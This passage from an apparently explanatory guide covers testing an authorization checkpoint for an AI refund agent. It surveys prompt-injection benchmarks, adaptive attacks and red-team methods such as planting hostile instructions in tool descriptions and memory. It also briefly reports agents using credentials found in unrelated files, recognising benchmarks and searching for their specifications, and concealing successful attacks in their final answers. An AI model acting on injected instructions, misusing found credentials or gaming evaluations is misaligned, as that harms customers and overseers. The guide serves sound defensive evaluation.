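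The correctness check compares the dates, amounts and products in a message with the shop's records. It would catch the agent promising $140 for a $40 kettle. But suppose a customer asks whether her electric kettle can go on a gas hob, and the agent answers, "Yes, that's fine." The recipient is right, the text contains nothing private or numerical, and nobody reads it during the ten minutes. Only a person or a second model with knowledge of kettles would stop that message.

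### Speed, reversibility and advance limits

The shop can hold most of its emails for ten minutes, which partly makes up for the difficulty of writing rules about free text. A trading firm often can't wait that long, but it can express much of its risk in numbers before the market opens. A robot has neither advantage, since it has to act within fractions of a second and many of its dangers depend on where people are standing. Companies should therefore be most cautious about giving agents control of heavy or fast machines near people.

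| Case | Speed | Reversibility | How far limits can be written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second | A firm can sell what it bought, but at the new price | Very far for amounts, totals and duplicates; not for whether the client meant this company |
| Refunds | Seconds, though most can wait for days | Easy while a payment is pending, difficult afterwards | Very far for amounts; less for claims of damage |
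| Robots | About a tenth of a second per decision | A robot can drive back, but an injury is permanent | Far for speed, distance and forbidden areas; less for dangers that depend on the surroundings |
| Databases | PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds | Good if a copy exists beyond the credential's reach, apart from the latest changes | Far for operations, tables and row counts; not for which rows are the right ones |
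| Messages | Seconds, though most can wait for minutes | None after sending | Far for recipients and numbers of messages; very little for the meaning of free text |

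## Testing the checkpoint and judging whether it works

Suppose the kettle shop has written its limits and placed its checkpoint, and the finance director has to decide whether the refund agent may handle real money. She needs to know whether the checkpoint stops the tool calls it should and whether customers still get their refunds. The shop can test both on a copy of its systems, with invented orders but the same rules, network settings and kinds of credential. It should agree before the test which results would lead her to reject the agent, because after months of work people are tempted to excuse a bad result.

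### Test the routes, then the rules

The tester should start by looking for a route to the payment service that avoids the checkpoint. If there is one, every later result applies only to an agent that doesn't use that route.

She logs in to the agent's machine with the agent's own permissions. She then tries to reach the payment service directly, from a script, through a browser session, and with any key she can find. She has to search the whole machine for keys, since the PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. She should also try operations that aren't on the agent's list of tools, because Millstone and colleagues warn that the checkpoint's rules don't cover operations nobody has mapped for it. If she finds even one way around the checkpoint, that is reason enough to reject the deployment until the shop closes that route.

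The next test uses calls whose expected results are written down in advance. For the refund rule, these include exactly $100, $100.01, a negative amount, a second refund on order 1182, and two simultaneous requests for the last $100 of the daily limit. The tester compares each expected result with both the checkpoint's decision and the payment ledger, because a refund could still go out after the checkpoint denies it.

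The set of test calls can have gaps too. To find them, the tester deliberately puts a fault in the rules, such as raising the limit from $100 to $1,000 or deleting the condition about earlier refunds, and runs the calls again. If every call still gives the expected result, the set is missing a case. Millstone and colleagues did this with their own code, and their tests caught all 23 faults that changed how the code behaved.

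### Add hostile text, then ordinary work

The tester now plants instructions in the data the agent reads, such as emails, order notes, attachments, web pages and tool descriptions. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models the same hostile text, either in a tool's reply or in its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the reply and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was.

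Most models had no large hidden weakness. Testing both places instead of replies alone raised the measured risk by a median of only 1.4 percentage points. But the shop can't know in advance whether its model is an exception.

Agents with a memory need a further test. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that common benchmarks cover attacks within one session, but an agent can also save a hostile instruction and follow it in a later session. The tester should therefore plant a hostile instruction, end the session and give the agent an unrelated task the next day.

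If the model ignores the hostile text, the checkpoint has nothing to stop, so the test provides no evidence about it. The tester should also replace the model with a short script that sends the forbidden calls directly. This shows what would happen if an attacker controlled the model completely.

To measure how often the checkpoint refuses legitimate work, the shop can take several hundred of last month's requests, remove the customers' names and run them without an attack. The sample should include awkward cases, such as partial refunds and customers with two similar orders. The shop needs its own sample because security tests contain few ordinary requests. Millstone and colleagues say their study included too few of them to establish a general rate of wrongful refusals.

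### Switch things off

While the agent is working, the tester switches off the policy decision point. The enforcement point should then refuse every call. She repeats the test with a slow decision point, a damaged rule file and a disconnected warehouse database, because software that handles a crash correctly may still let calls through after a time-out. When she restores everything, no refund should go out twice.

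The tester also runs the revocation drill described earlier, with the agent making one small refund per second. If the payment service keeps accepting the agent's calls for ten minutes after she revokes the credential, a hijacked agent could make 600 more refunds at that rate. At $100 each, they would total $60,000, but the shop's daily limit would stop them at $25,000.

She should repeat the drill with a token that the agent has passed to another agent, and again while an approval is pending. The slowest service matters most, because an intruder can keep using it the longest.

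### Four measures

The tests produce four numbers:

- forbidden actions completed = attempts in which a forbidden action took effect / all attempts to cause one
- legitimate tasks completed = legitimate tasks finished correctly / all legitimate tasks in the test
- wrongful refusals = permitted calls that the checkpoint refused / all permitted calls that the agent made
- delay added per call = time with the checkpoint − time without it

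How many forbidden actions the agent completes is informative only alongside how many legitimate tasks it completes. A checkpoint that refuses every call stops all forbidden actions, but it also stops the agent from doing its job. A weak model can also score well on forbidden actions, because it may fail at the attacker's task as often as at the customer's. The shop should therefore run the legitimate tasks with and without the checkpoint, to separate the checkpoint's effect from the agent's own failures.

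Wrongful refusals should be measured separately from task completion because even a small rate per call can disrupt many tasks. If the checkpoint wrongly refuses 2% of permitted calls, independently, a task with ten permitted calls has a 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, chance of at least one wrongful refusal. The agent may still finish the task in another permitted way, and then the completion rate won't reflect the refusal.

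An average can also hide the worst delays. An extra 50 milliseconds per call adds only 100 seconds across the invoice agent's 2,000 calls. But if 1% of the calls are delayed by 30 seconds, those 20 calls add ten minutes. The shop should report the median delay and the slowest 1%, and separately count time spent waiting for human approval.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the source of many of the attack figures in earlier sections, became a common test for attacks on agents with tools. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each security case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The hostile text is in data that the agent reads while doing the task. Pairing the 97 user tasks with the attacker's goals in each setting gives 629 cases.

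After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated bank or inbox to see whether the user or the attacker succeeded. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because text that manipulates the agent could also manipulate the judge.

AgentDojo reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly under attack, and the share of attacks that reach their goal. In 2024, the models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents. A simple defence, in which GPT-4o chose its tools before reading any outside data, cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

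Debenedetti and colleagues wanted others to add new attacks to AgentDojo, because it is easy to build a defence that stops only one particular attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, took up the idea, fixing faults in the test cases and adding attacker goals such as running a malicious program and sending out all of a user's files. It published the result as *AgentDojo-Inspect* under its former name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

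### AgentDyn and other recent results

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes defences look more practical than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Its data also contains few helpful instructions, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent follow its first plan and ignore every instruction it finds.

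In AgentDyn, all 60 tasks require a change of plan and contain at least one helpful instruction. The benchmark has 560 attack cases, and an average task takes about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
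| PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL has the best result in the last column, but it didn't complete a single task. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, completed 55.0% of the tasks when there was no attack. Attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn.

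CaMeL may still be useful despite these results. AgentDyn consists entirely of tasks that a fixed plan handles badly, and the researchers told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. Most of the shop's refunds follow the same few steps, so a fixed plan could work well for them. The shop should give more weight to tests that resemble its own work.

Newer studies still use both benchmarks. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, puts a model in front of every tool call and measures completed tasks as well as successful attacks. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested attacks from AgentDojo with rule enforcement switched off and on. Enforcement cut the attacks' success rate from 50.7% to 2.5% for GPT-5.5, but only from 76.8% to 47.3% for Grok 4. A company that changes its model should therefore repeat the tests, even if the checkpoint stays the same.

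### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with fixed attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and try others. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest attack already in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time against a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, but a low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark can still mislead a reviewer.

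Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. Across five harmful goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically all of the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some goals must have been much harder than others. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each goal separately. The finance director can learn very little from an average that combines sending a harmless email with stealing a user's files.

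The preprint *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap across several defences on a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

Public competitions test agents against many human attackers at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, describes a competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks got an agent to violate its policy. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for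 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Every model failed at least once, and successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. But the participants could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks rather than a real-world rate. A separate checkpoint could also have stopped some of the harmful actions.

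A failed attack is evidence that a defence works only if the attacker was capable of succeeding. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an automated adaptive attack, but the attacking software never received a signal it could learn from. The paper rightly does not count the attack's failure as a success for the defence.

Millstone and colleagues used a better control. Their adaptive attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 runs without the checkpoint and in 2 of 227 with it. But they didn't tell the attacker the checkpoint's rules, which a determined criminal might learn, so the shop should give its testers the rules.

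### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the shop runs 300 independent trials and the checkpoint never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

So a checkpoint that fails about 1% of the time still has a one in twenty chance of a perfect test. At 2,000 comparable calls a day, that would mean an average of up to 20 failures a day. For large numbers of trials, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials:

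| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures per day at 2,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, or roughly 30 failures a day.

If the shop runs 30 scenarios ten times each, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. A fixed rule always makes the same decision on the same inputs, so repeating a call adds almost no evidence. Millstone and colleagues counted repeated and reworded versions of a task as one scenario, which reduced their 3,621 trials to 35 scenarios.

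The trials must also resemble the daily work. Three hundred refunds in dollars provide little evidence about refunds in euros. Agents may also behave differently during a test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes agents that began to recognise a benchmark and searched the internet for its specification. The shop should at least keep the expected answers off the agent's machine.

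Random trials on ordinary messages estimate the checkpoint's average failure rate. They don't bound the failure rate against attackers, who can search for the message most likely to get through. If one message in a million always gets through, 300 random trials have a 99.97% chance of missing it.

To limit what an attacker can do, the shop needs an argument that covers every possible input. The shop can show, for example, that the rule never permits a refund above $100, whatever the customer writes, and that no other route leads to the payment service. The argument holds only if its assumptions are true, so the shop has to search for other routes first.

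### What the log must record

Months after a refund, a customer or an auditor may ask why the shop paid it. For the $40 kettle, the log should contain the following:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent and its version, the principal, the task and any other agents involved |
| Proposed call | The time, the tool, order 1182, $40 and a unique identifier |
| Sources | The email and records that the agent had read, and where each argument came from |
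| Decision | The version of the rules, the facts the checkpoint looked up, and the result |
| Approval | The approver, the exact call on their screen and the time, if a person was involved |
| Effect | The request that reached the payment service, its reply and the ledger entry |

The log must record the facts as they were at the time, because somebody may later correct the warehouse record. It should also include refused calls. The same identifier should appear in the payment service's own log so that an investigator can match the two. The agent must not be able to change any of these records, and its own account of events isn't enough. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues designed, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer also concealed it.

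The log should not contain passwords or keys. It also contains a lot of information about what employees do, so Millstone and colleagues recommend recording as little as possible and deleting it soon, while keeping important rule changes and approvals traceable to a person. The shop has to weigh early deletion against the chance that it will need the log when a customer complains months later.

The shop can test the log by giving a colleague the records of one completed refund and one refused call from the trials. If she can't explain both from them alone, the log is missing something.

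### What a reviewer should ask for

Before accepting the agent, the finance director should ask for:

- a list of every route to the payment service, with the result of trying each one
- the calls with known answers, including whether they exposed rules that the tester had broken on purpose
- all four measures, with and without the checkpoint, and the number of independent scenarios behind them
- separate results for each harmful action and each place where hostile text can enter
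- a report from testers who knew the rules and could adapt, stating how long they had and whether they succeeded without the checkpoint
- the results of switching off the decision point, and the time each service took to enforce a revocation
- one completed and one refused call, reconstructed from the log
- the versions of the model, tools and rules in the test, and a list of changes that would require a new one
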